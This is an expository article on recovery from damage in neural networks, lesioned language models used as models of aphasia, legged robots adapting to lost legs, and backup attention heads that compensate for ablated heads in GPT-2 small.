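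| State of the network | Weights | Output for A | Output for B | Squared error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 and 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Damage to the first weight | 5 and 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| The same network after retraining on A | 4 and 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Damage to the second weight | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| The same network after retraining on A | 2 and 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Retraining lowers both weights by the same amount because both contribute equally to A's output. B improves in one case and gets worse in the other, but its average squared error falls from 2 to 1. The original weights were one of many solutions for A, so moving to the nearest solution tends to bring the network closer to its original weights, which also worked for B. If B had depended only on a third weight, retraining on A could not have helped it.

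Stone and Jupp, in *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007), proved that this kind of recovery necessarily follows from distributed storage. They connect it to people who relearn some words of a forgotten language and find that others come back too.

An untreated item can also improve because the network learns a general rule from the treated items. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) calls this generalisation, and uses "recovery" only for improvement that depends on what the network originally learned. One way to separate the two would be to train a new network on the treated items alone. If the damaged network did better than the new one on the untreated items, the difference would come from the damaged network's earlier learning.

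The type of damage also determines whether the original method can return. Noise leaves every connection in place, so retraining can in principle restore the old weights. If connections are missing, the remaining ones have to produce the old output with different weights. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes something close to true recovery in a language model that had learned to complete a number with a larger one. Corrupting the model eliminated some of the components it used for this task. After three passes through the original training examples, those components had re-formed and behaved much as before.

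### Substituting a correlated signal

Retraining cannot restore a lost input, but the network may be able to use another input that carries some of the same information. Suppose a network receives two signals, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its task is to output the value of *x*₁. Both signals have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The network can do the task perfectly by copying *x*₁ and giving *x*₂ a weight of 0.

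If *x*₁ stops arriving, the output stays at zero. The average squared error is then 1.00, the same as from always guessing the mean. The second signal still arrives, but the network makes no use of it until retraining gives it a weight. If that weight is *w* and the correlation is *r*, then

average squared error = 1 − 2*wr* + *w*²

The error is smallest when *w* equals *r*. The best new rule is therefore 0.8 times *x*₂, which gives

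1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8² = 0.36

The substitute explains 64 per cent of the variance in *x*₁. Further training can't remove the remaining error, because *x*₂ doesn't contain the missing information.

Now suppose that the correlation falls to 0.2 and the network keeps its new rule:

1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8² = 1.32

The network now does worse than if it had ignored *x*₂ and always guessed the mean. This happens whenever the correlation drops below 0.4, and testing under the old conditions would not reveal it. Retraining would help only a little, since the best rule for a correlation of 0.2 still has an error of 0.96. Kim may have had a similar problem when she traced shapes in a mirror, because the mirror changed the usual relation between what she saw and how her hand moved.

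A developer can prepare the network for the loss by leaving *x*₁ out of a random half of the training examples. The best weights are then about 0.53 for *x*₁ and 0.59 for *x*₂. If *x*₁ later disappears permanently, the error is 0.40 without retraining. But the prepared network also has an error of 0.12 while both signals are working, whereas the unprepared network has none.

### Relearning can shape the symptoms

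By the time a clinician tests a patient, some of the errors may come from the brain's adjustment to the injury rather than directly from the damage. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage* (2005), Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words, then retrained it to see whether relearning could help explain surface dyslexia, in which people have particular trouble with rare words that have irregular spellings.

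In *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, Jarvis, Klar and Klein (2025) studied semantic dementia, in which neurons in the front of the temporal lobe waste away and patients gradually lose their knowledge of categories. They trained a network to list the features of objects in a hierarchy of categories, then deleted neurons one after another while continuing to train it. The network reproduced the patients' pattern of loss only when it could relearn during the deletions. This was a deep linear network, in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs, and the conclusion may not apply to networks with more complicated outputs.

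### Language models as models of aphasia

Many recent models of aphasia leave out relearning. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared 278 stroke patients with LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. The patients had named 175 pictures in a standard test. The researchers sorted the answers into seven categories, including correct answers, failures to answer, invented words, and real words related to the right one by meaning ("moth" for "butterfly") or by sound ("buttercup" for "butterfly").

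They added noise to the weights of the model's language system, one layer at a time, and left its vision system intact. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, noise level and share of affected units, each with 50 random selections of units, for a total of 200,000 runs. For 97.8 per cent of patients, at least one run matched the patient's score in six or more of the seven categories.

A search this large will find some matches by luck. When the team took the best combination for each patient and used its median result across the 50 random selections, only 55.8 per cent of patients had a match that good. In another check, 35 per cent of patients matched at least one of five combinations drawn at random, compared with 26 per cent of artificial profiles that had realistic numbers in each category but no links between categories. The damaged model therefore reproduces some of the structure in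 patients' errors, though much less than the headline figure suggests.

The model also made too few errors of sound. These made up about 8 per cent of its answers when the noise was in the most susceptible layer, compared with an average of 38 per cent in the patients who made them most. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model doesn't organise its vocabulary by sound. They claim only that the model's outputs are similar to the patients', not that the mechanisms are. The patients had also had an average of nearly four years to adapt since their strokes, whereas the model wasn't retrained.

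The resemblance was weaker when models had to produce longer text. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set some or all of the weights in individual components to zero in five models with about a billion weights each. They scored the models' outputs and 6,000 samples from people with and without aphasia on the same list of symptoms. Repetitive loops appeared in 43.4 per cent of the models' outputs and 10.9 per cent of the human samples. The method probably exaggerated this difference, because the models always chose the most likely next word, which can encourage loops. Trouble finding words appeared in 0.3 per cent of the models' outputs and 22.2 per cent of the human samples. In a smaller set scored by speech-language specialists, 50 of the 306 human samples and none of the 255 model outputs fitted a classical aphasia syndrome.

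The location of the damage matters in large models too. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing most attention heads, which carry information between words, does little harm, but damaging a handful of critical neurons can reduce a model's output to repetitive noise. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that the effects resemble aphasia more closely when researchers damage components linked to a particular type of aphasia than when they damage an equal number at random.

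Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, damaged a language model and then retrained it. Each of the model's 16 layers contains 64 small subnetworks called experts and uses eight of them for each piece of text. The researchers ranked the experts by how much losing each one lowered the model's scores on grammar or meaning. They then replaced the weights of the most important experts with random values to imitate Broca's aphasia, which disrupts grammar, or Wernicke's aphasia, which leaves speech fluent but often senseless. They kept the damaged experts fixed and retrained the others on everyday conversations.

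| Test | Intact | Damaged | Retrained on conversations | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 44% |
| Agreement with people's ratings of similarity in meaning (1 is perfect) | 0.569 | 0.089 | 0.210 | 25% |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a recovery of more than 40 per cent, but grammar recovered that much and meaning did not. When they instead retrained the model on the same kind of questions as the tests, its scores rose to 98.9 per cent and 0.619, both higher than before the damage. The intact model had not had this practice, so the scores cannot be used to tell how much of the lost ability returned. Giving the intact model the same practice would show how much the damage still limited what the model could learn.

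## Legged robots that lose a leg or a motor

Plaut could retrain a damaged reading network by running through its words 50 times, but a robot that breaks a leg far from a workshop can make only a few attempts at walking, since each one takes time and a fall may break something else. Engineers therefore try to give the robot useful experience before it is damaged, usually in simulation, where falls do no harm.

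In the traditional method, the robot works out which part has failed, then switches to a plan that its designers wrote for that failure. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni, 2026) applies this method to a four-legged robot. The software detects a failed leg from the robot's own sensors so that the controller can select a suitable three-legged gait. The traditional method fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody has written the right plan. An 18-motor robot has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations of working and stopped motors to plan for, and its legs can also bend, jam or snap off.

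### A repertoire of gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, introduced Intelligent Trial and Error, a method that works without a diagnosis or a plan for each injury. While the robot is intact, a computer prepares a repertoire of different behaviours. After damage, the robot tests a few of them and uses each result to revise its predictions of how well the others will work.

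Their main test robot was a hexapod (a six-legged robot) with 18 motors and a depth camera for estimating its speed. Its gait depends on 36 numbers that set how far and when the joints move. Each number can take 21 values, which gives far too many gaits to try them all. The researchers therefore sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Rounding each share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent gives 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait. Some of these kinds barely use one of the legs, so they are of little use to an intact robot but useful to one that has lost that leg.

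To fill the repertoire, the computer simulated the intact robot on flat ground. It began with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly picked a stored gait, changed some of its 36 numbers at random and simulated the result. If the new gait was the first of its kind, or faster than the stored gait of that kind, the computer kept it. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks, the repertoire held about 13,000 gaits, most of which an ordinary search for the fastest gait would have discarded.

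If the robot later slows down by more than a set amount, it goes through these steps:

1. It picks the gait with the highest predicted speed, after adding a small bonus for uncertainty.
2. It walks with that gait for five seconds and measures its speed.
3. It revises the predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
4. It stops if its best measured speed is at least 90 per cent of the highest speed it now predicts for any gait. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

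The third step uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from measured values nearby and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. The robot starts from the simulated speed and corrects it by the error it has just observed, in proportion to how similar the two gaits are. After a single test of gait *a*, the prediction for any gait *x* is

new prediction for *x* = simulated speed of *x* + similarity of *x* to *a* × (measured speed of *a* − simulated speed of *a*)

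Similarity is 1 for identical gaits and falls towards 0 as the pattern of ground contact differs. After several tests the formula becomes

*μ*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**m** − **p**)

Here *μ*(*x*) is the new prediction and *P*(*x*) is the simulated speed. The list **m** contains the measured speeds of the tested gaits, **p** their simulated speeds, and **k** their similarities to *x*. The matrix **K** contains the similarities between the tested gaits, and its inverse keeps two nearly identical tests from counting twice. The researchers also add a small allowance for measurement error.

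Suppose a robot has three gaits and loses a leg that gait A depends on. Gait B uses the legs much as A does, and gait C uses them differently. The robot tries A first because it was the fastest in simulation, but measures a speed of only 0.10 metres per second.

| Gait | Simulated speed (m/s) | Similarity to A | Prediction after testing A (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.36 + 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.40) = 0.12 |
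| C | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.30 + 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.40) = 0.27 |

The best measured speed, 0.10, is below 90 per cent of 0.27, so the robot continues and tries C. If C reaches 0.26, the search ends after two trials, without testing B, because no other gait has a higher prediction. Skipping B saves time if B is as bad as A, but the robot misses a good gait if B works well. With the setting the researchers chose, one test noticeably changed the predictions for about a tenth of the repertoire. Spreading each result more widely made the search faster but increased the risk of missing a good gait.

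### How well the repertoire works

Cully and colleagues tested the hexapod intact, with four kinds of leg damage, and with a makeshift repair to the tip of one leg. They ran 40 experiments in each condition. The standard gait in the comparison is hand-designed and alternates two sets of three legs.

| Condition | Speed with the standard gait (m/s) | Median speed after the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
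| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The recovery looks very large when compared with the standard gait, because that gait barely moves a damaged robot. But across the four kinds of leg damage, the substitute gaits reached only 53 to 75 per cent of the 0.32 metres per second that the same search achieved on the intact robot.

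The median search for these four kinds of damage took 66 seconds and eight trials. Cully and colleagues describe recovery in less than two minutes, which is true of most runs, but the slowest 5 per cent took more than 134 seconds.

The researchers then tested the method in simulation with parts of it disabled, on a robot missing each of its six legs in turn. After 17 trials, the complete method reached a median of 0.26 metres per second. Picking gaits at random from the repertoire reached 0.21. A statistical search of the 36 numbers without a repertoire reached only 0.04, and 0.08 after 150 trials. Most of the benefit therefore came from the gaits the computer had stored before the damage. The simulated speeds also helped, because the same statistical search of the repertoire reached only 0.20 when it started without them.

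The repertoire, which the computer built for flat ground, also helped simulated robots with a missing leg walk on slopes of up to 10 degrees. On steeper slopes, the robots walked more slowly and needed more trials. The researchers blame this mainly on the simple controller, which could not keep the legs vertical on a slope.

They also applied the method to an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. They jammed joints, gave them a permanent offset, or did both, in 14 combinations, and ran each combination 15 times. In 12 of the combinations, the arm always got within 5 centimetres of the centre of the bin, with a median of fewer than 11 attempts. In the other two, it succeeded 60 and 80 per cent of the time.

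Cully and colleagues explain that the solutions to these two cases were not in the repertoire. The computer had kept only one arrangement of the joints for each point the gripper could reach, although an arm with eight joints can usually reach a point in many ways. The selection favored arrangements that bent all the joints by similar amounts. This is sensible for an intact arm, but it can discard the awkward positions that an arm with a jammed joint needs.

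A varied repertoire also has to contain good behaviours. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a robot that learns its repertoire in the real world instead of in simulation. In simulated tests of damage to an upper-leg joint, searching this repertoire by Intelligent Trial and Error worked better than two other methods. When a whole leg failed, one of those methods did better; its stored skills were less varied, but all of them had to be nearly as good as the best.

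### Gaits that fail after a short trial

Five seconds of walking is enough to measure speed, but a gait that works for five seconds can still fail later. If each stride tips the body a little further or turns it slightly off course, the error builds up until the robot falls or walks in a circle. Trials can also affect one another, because each starts from the position the last one left the robot in.

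Minjoong Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, designed a method for these conditions and tested it on a simulated hexapod. In advance, a computer ran 1,944 tests of candidate gaits on damaged bodies, each lasting 12 seconds, and learned to predict how well each gait would last. After damage, the robot tries one of 24 gaits for 0.75 seconds, and for another 0.75 seconds if the gait starts well. It then walks briefly with the best gait found so far before trying another. It has at most ten trials and never returns to a neutral position between them.

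For each predicted outcome, the robot uses a cautious estimate:

cautious estimate = prediction − *β* × uncertainty

The value of *β* is 0.5 on the first trial and 0.35 afterwards. On the first trial, a prediction of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.30 counts as 0.35, so it ranks below a prediction of 0.42 with an uncertainty of 0.05, which counts as 0.395. Intelligent Trial and Error instead adds a bonus for uncertainty, because an untested gait may be the best. Subtracting uncertainty makes more sense when a bad trial also spoils the start of the next one.

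Kim scored the robot's walking on speed, straightness, energy use and stability, each from 0 to 1 relative to the intact robot. The overall quality is the fourth root of the product of these four scores, so a single bad score lowers it sharply. For example, three scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 give a quality of 0.4, although their ordinary average is 0.61.

Kim compared the new method with one inspired by Intelligent Trial and Error on 108 tasks that varied the kind of damage, the leg affected, the ground friction, the moment of damage and the available gaits. In a final three seconds of walking, quality was 0.106 higher on average with the new method. The share of tasks that ended in very poor walking, with a quality of 0.05 or less, was 27.8 percentage points lower. The improvement in quality was largest, at 0.164, when both joints of a leg locked. It was 0.095 after the loss of a whole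 leg (amputation) and 0.060 after the loss of its lower part (fracture).

This is a weak test of the original Intelligent Trial and Error. Kim's version of it had 24 gaits to choose from instead of 13,000, and tested each for at most 1.5 seconds of walking. It also seems to have done slightly worse than no adaptation, because its short trials led the robot to switch to gaits that were no better on average. The new method beat Kim's version by 0.106 but beat an unchanged gait by only 0.086, so Kim's version must have averaged 0.020 less than the unchanged gait.

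Even with the new method, the robot walked badly after losing all or part of a leg. Kim calculated a recovery score that combines how well the robot walked during the search and in the final run. When the robot kept its gait unchanged, it scored 0.418 with a locked leg but only about 0.10 after an amputation or fracture. The new method raised the amputation and fracture scores to about 0.13, but neither gain was statistically clear.

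The search ended after one trial in 25 of the 36 amputation tasks and in 25 of the fracture tasks. Under Kim's rules, this happens only when the chosen gait scores below 0.35 as the robot continues with it, so these searches ended because the gait was poor. Cully's robot, by contrast, stopped searching when it found a gait that was good enough.

Searching for a new gait can also reduce overall performance. With a locked leg, the new method's final gait scored 0.098 higher than the unchanged one, but its average recovery score was 0.035 lower. The old gait still worked fairly well, so time spent trying worse gaits may have outweighed the benefit, though a difference of this size could be due to chance.

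Predicting how long a gait will last may not explain the method's success. When Kim removed the penalty for uncertainty in a smaller set of tests, final quality fell by 0.068. But ranking gaits by their early quality instead of later quality made no clear difference.

### Robots that model their own bodies

A robot can also build a model of its damaged body and compute a gait to suit it, which engineers call self-modelling. An early example, from 2006, was a four-legged robot with eight motors and two tilt sensors. It started with no model of how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement, and its software generated 15 candidate models of the body that could explain the resulting tilt. The software then looked for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, since the result would help to eliminate the wrong ones. After 16 movements, it used the best model to find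 a way of moving forward. When the robot lost part of a leg, it repeated the process, inferred that the leg was shorter, and computed a new gait.

Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, replaced the explicit plan of the body with a neural network. The network receives five images from a camera on the front of a legged robot and a proposed command to its 12 motors, and predicts how far the robot will move and turn. About five times a second, the robot compares the predictions for 100 commands and carries out the best command. A mismatch between the predicted and actual motion is a sign of damage. Retraining the network on new images from the damaged robot restores its ability to walk.

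According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), self-modelling requires many measurements but can handle very large changes. Methods that search directly for a better gait often depend on the damaged robot still resembling the simulated one.

If engineers have an accurate model and know which legs are missing, the robot can avoid physical trials. Farghdani and Chhabra did this with a real hexapod in *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025). Their program first chooses an order for lifting the remaining legs that keeps at least three on the ground. It then simulates 30 variations of the legs' movements, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this for up to 60 rounds. The search takes less than an hour and needs no repertoire.

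With both middle legs missing, the robot had moved 1.5 centimetres forward in ten seconds, but with the new gait it moved 52.7 centimetres. With one middle leg missing, it improved from 26.6 to 66.9 centimetres, and its unwanted turn shrank from 64 degrees to 13. It had fallen when it lost a front leg, but with a new gait it covered 69.5 centimetres. When it also lacked the rear leg on the other side, it covered only 28.1 centimetres and turned by nearly 20 degrees. The robot generally did less well than the simulation predicted, partly because the model simplified friction.

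This robot avoids the risk of falling during a search, but someone has to specify which legs are lost. It also treats a partly damaged leg as missing, so it doesn't use what that leg can still do, and it must be able to hold the leg out of the way.

### Adapting through memory

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single neural network, also called LocoFormer, to control many kinds of robot. Training took place in simulation on about 100,000 program-generated robots, which had two or four legs, sometimes with wheels, and varied widely in their joints, weight and other properties. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to increase a numerical reward, in this case mainly for moving as commanded. The method uses no stored gaits and no explicit model of the body. The network receives no description of the body it controls, so it must infer the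 body's properties from how the robot responds to its commands.

Its weights stay fixed after training. It adapts by using a memory of the robot's recent states and its own commands. The network processes this record in blocks of 128 time steps, and each layer can also draw on the block before the current one. With six layers, information can reach the current block from as many as six earlier ones:

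(6 + 1) × 128 = 896 time steps

At 50 steps a second, that is about 18 seconds. The memory is kept after a fall, and the training rewarded performance over several attempts, so the network could use what it learned from a fall in later attempts. In one demonstration, a real robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third.

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it had not been trained on. Each robot had to travel towards a goal over rough ground in 1,000 different environments. A score of 1 means that the robot covered the whole distance.

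| Controller | Average score on the ten robots | Lowest score on any robot |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| A simpler memory network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| A network given the body's measurements, with a memory of about 1.3 seconds | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| A network trained on the same robot | 0.99 | 0.97 |

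The simpler memory network had the same training, so varied experience alone does not explain LocoFormer's results. Its lowest score was on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles. LocoFormer's score on this robot rose from 0.87 to 0.96 after five seconds of practice. But these were intact robots of familiar general types, so the scores measure how well LocoFormer handles a new body, and only indirectly how well it would handle a broken one.

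The evidence on damage comes from demonstrations with real robots. In one, Liu and colleagues locked a knee of a four-legged Unitree Go2 while it was walking. The robot tipped forward, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs, and was walking again after two or three seconds. The training had included no three-legged robots. In another, they removed the lower part of each leg. The robot stepped on the spot at first, then began to swing its thighs much further and moved forward on the stumps. Liu and colleagues say at one point in the paper that this took seven to eight seconds, and at another that it took "tens of seconds".

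The LocoFormer paper reports no success rates for either kind of damage. The demonstrations show that LocoFormer can find these substitutes, but not how often it does.

LocoFormer can also stop using a substitute when the original method becomes available again. When the researchers locked a rolling robot's wheels, it began to walk, and once they unlocked them, it went back to rolling, which uses less energy. The mice in the experiment by Quintana and colleagues likewise returned to using their visual cortex once it worked again.

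### Estimating what has changed

LocoFormer's memory represents damage to the body only implicitly, so people can't easily read it off. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) use two networks instead. The first uses only the last 0.4 seconds of movement to estimate how far each joint can move and how much weight the robot is carrying. The second uses these estimates to control the legs. They trained the first network on simulated robots with known joint limits and loads, so it could learn directly from the errors in its estimates.

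In simulation, this arrangement generally did better than a network that, like LocoFormer, computed commands directly from recent movements. The comparison did not include LocoFormer itself, which was trained on 100,000 robots, so the result supports using explicit estimates only in this narrower setting.

Li and colleagues also tested a real Go2, which weighs 15.7 kilograms, in ten trials per condition. They restricted the joints of its front right leg or placed battery packs on its back. A trial failed if the robot fell or any of its joints moved too fast.

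| Change to the robot | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Leg joints limited to 30% of their range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Leg joints limited to 10% of their range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Extra load of 2.5 kg | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Extra load of 5 kg | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Ten trials give only a rough success rate, but LocoFormer's demonstrations cannot give one at all. Li and colleagues describe stable walking with a fully locked leg, though in the most severe joint condition the robot failed seven times out of ten. In these trials the change was present from the start. Li and colleagues also made sudden changes while the robot was walking, and they describe examples without giving success rates. With its front right leg restricted to 30 per cent of its range, the robot used that leg as a crutch and stepped forward with the other front leg.

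The method assumes a basic body plan and estimates only a few of the body's properties. It could represent a stiff knee accurately, but it has no direct way to represent a missing shin.

Other recent controllers also infer faults from movement. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes one that keeps Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot, walking after a motor suddenly loses power. Its developers tested the controller on uneven ground in simulation and on flat ground with the real robot.

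*FT-WBC* (2026), which studies legged robots that carry an arm, notes that training on a wider range of faults does not fully prepare a robot for faults outside that range. It also points out that walking may be only part of the task. These robots tilt and shift their bodies to help the arm reach, so a failed leg motor can interfere with the arm even if the robot keeps walking.

### Stored gaits and learned responses

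A repertoire and LocoFormer's training both give a robot skills before it is damaged, but in different forms. The repertoire contains finished gaits for one robot design. Engineers can inspect it to see, for example, whether it includes a gait that spares the middle left leg. After damage, the robot can choose only from these gaits, and it needs separate trials and a measure of success to do so.

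LocoFormer's weights encode a learned way of responding to what the body does. It can produce movements that nobody stored and adjust them continuously, so it could begin to recover within seconds. However, engineers have no list of the injuries it can handle and can find out only by testing them. Training it also took about 500 times as much computing as training a controller for a single robot, though it trained on 100,000 robots, so the amount per robot was small.

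The evidence for Intelligent Trial and Error is older but more complete. Cully and colleagues ran 40 experiments on a real hexapod in each condition and identified two conditions in which the robotic arm often failed. LocoFormer's demonstrations include more drastic changes to the body, but without success rates, it is unclear whether LocoFormer recovers more reliably.

The two approaches also have different limits. If no stored gait suits the damage, Intelligent Trial and Error can at best find the least bad one. The robot may still stop searching and settle for that gait, because its stopping rule compares the speed it has reached with the speeds it now predicts for the other stored gaits, and those predictions fall as trials go badly. LocoFormer isn't limited to a fixed set of gaits. It walked on three legs without having trained on three-legged robots, presumably because shifting weight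 and lengthening strides had been useful on many of its training bodies. It could still fail after an injury that required a movement unlike any it had learned in training, and nobody has mapped which injuries would do so.

### Damage outside the prepared skills

A robot with no suitable gait and no training on similar bodies can still search for a better gait, starting from the one it has. Zhang (2026), in *Nine Trials to Recover*, measured how much this helps in simulated soft robots. Each robot is a grid of up to 25 blocks, some of which stretch and shrink to move it. Zhang disabled a fifth of these moving blocks and gave the robot nine trials. The robot kept its old gait but changed the timing of the blocks. The first three trials made progressively larger random changes, and a Gaussian process chose the other six. If none of the nine beat the old gait, the robot went back to it.

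Zhang tested 75 new bodies, each with two patterns of damage, and counted only the worse result for each body. Sixty-nine bodies improved. Among the 62 that the damage had made worse, the search regained 66.3 per cent of the total loss. The median recovery was lower, at 42.1 per cent, because some large recoveries raised the total. In a separate test that removed a tenth of the blocks, 71 of 75 bodies improved.

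Zhang's robots began with a gait made for their intact bodies and changed only its timing. The hexapod that searched without a repertoire began with random gaits and had 36 numbers to set, so its much worse result, no working gait in 17 trials, is not a fair comparison. Like a repertoire, a single gait that worked before the damage is a form of prior skill, and a local search can make good use of it when enough of the body remains.

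A robot can lose too many legs to keep walking steadily. Farghdani and Chhabra's hexapod needs at least two working legs on each side to stay balanced throughout its stride. If either side has fewer, their program returns an error instead of a gait. A different program might find a way to drag the body along, but it would have to drop the balance requirement.

On average, Zhang's improved gaits also stretched the most heavily loaded parts of the body slightly more than the old gait did, which could matter for a robot that is already damaged. When Zhang allowed only the tested gaits that stretched the body no more than the old one, the robots kept 48.7 per cent of their average gain.

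## Backup attention heads in a language model

LocoFormer adapted to a locked knee without changing its weights, but it needed two or three seconds of movement to do so. Some language models, also with fixed weights, compensate for a lost part within the single pass that predicts the next word. Researchers have studied this most closely in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. Their main test uses sentences with two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", and the model scores the correct name higher in about 99 per cent of such sentences.

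### How the parts of a model add up

A language model splits a text into words and fragments of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each. In GPT-2 small, these lists pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a small network called an MLP. An attention head gives every earlier word a weight and carries information to the current word, mostly from the words with the largest weights. An MLP works on one word's list at a time.

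Each component calculates a list of its own and adds it to the list it reads. Every later component can read this running sum, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum and converts it into a score, or logit, for each possible next word. If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by a margin of *m*, "Mary" is *e*ᵐ times as likely as "John". A margin of 2.57 makes it about 13 times as likely.

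Because the outputs add together, researchers can calculate how much each component contributes to a logit or a margin by itself. This is its direct effect. Its total effect is how much the output changes when they remove the component and let all the later ones recalculate. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.2. Changes later in the model have made up the other 0.3, which researchers call self-repair:

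self-repair = direct effect − fall in output = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

### Three heads that copy a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes the sentences with two names. Their explanation involves 26 heads, which together identify the name that occurs twice and output the other. Some early heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Four heads in the middle layers carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three of those later heads, the name movers, then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.

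The researchers knocked out all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any copies. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is right but keeps what those sentences have in common. The margin fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads were now raising the logit of the right name, and the researchers called eight of them backup name movers.

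Only four of the eight backup heads behave much like the name movers in the intact model. Of the others, two give equal weight to both names, one favours "John", and one seems to track the subject of each clause. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, add that backup heads also copy names in other kinds of text when nothing has been removed. They are therefore degenerate parts with their own functions, rather than spares used only after a failure.

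Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off for the list arbitrarily, and only six of the eight heads could have responded to the loss. The other two are in the same layer as the earliest name movers. All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them adds to it, so the output of these two is the same with or without the name movers.

### The margin before and after the loss

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal by setting the three heads' outputs to zero. On their sentences, the margin fell 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29. They also added up the direct effects of all 144 heads before and after the removal.

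| Contribution to the margin | Intact model | Without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Rest of the model | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Margin for the right name | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backup heads' contribution tripled, but this made up for less than half of the loss. The other 133 heads made up for slightly more, as their net effect changed from opposing the right name to supporting it. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that, after the knockout, one of the two heads that lower the right name's logit lowered it less and the other began to raise it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces such changes to an opposition between heads that already exists in the intact model.

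The backup heads respond more strongly the more the name movers are weakened. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers by 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, the size of the backups' output grew by 4, 8, 11 and 15 per cent respectively. The backups' contribution to the margin tripled although their output grew so little, so they must mainly have changed what they added to the stream rather than how much they added.

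Removing the backup heads as well exposes how much the model depends on having one group or the other.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven separate removals added up. For random sets of the same size, the two totals are about equal. Monkeys that lost both of their main eye-movement areas likewise did much worse than the effects of losing each area alone would suggest. With all eleven heads removed, the model still scored the right name higher in 71 per cent of sentences, so other components must also support the answer.

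The backup heads also share a weakness with the name movers, because both use the signal that steers heads away from the repeated name. When Gong and colleagues removed the middle-layer heads that carry this signal, the margin fell by 1.31, about as much as when they removed all eleven later heads. This is a common-cause failure, as when engine debris disabled all three of the DC-10's hydraulic systems.

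### Self-repair in other models and ordinary text

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still strengthen it.

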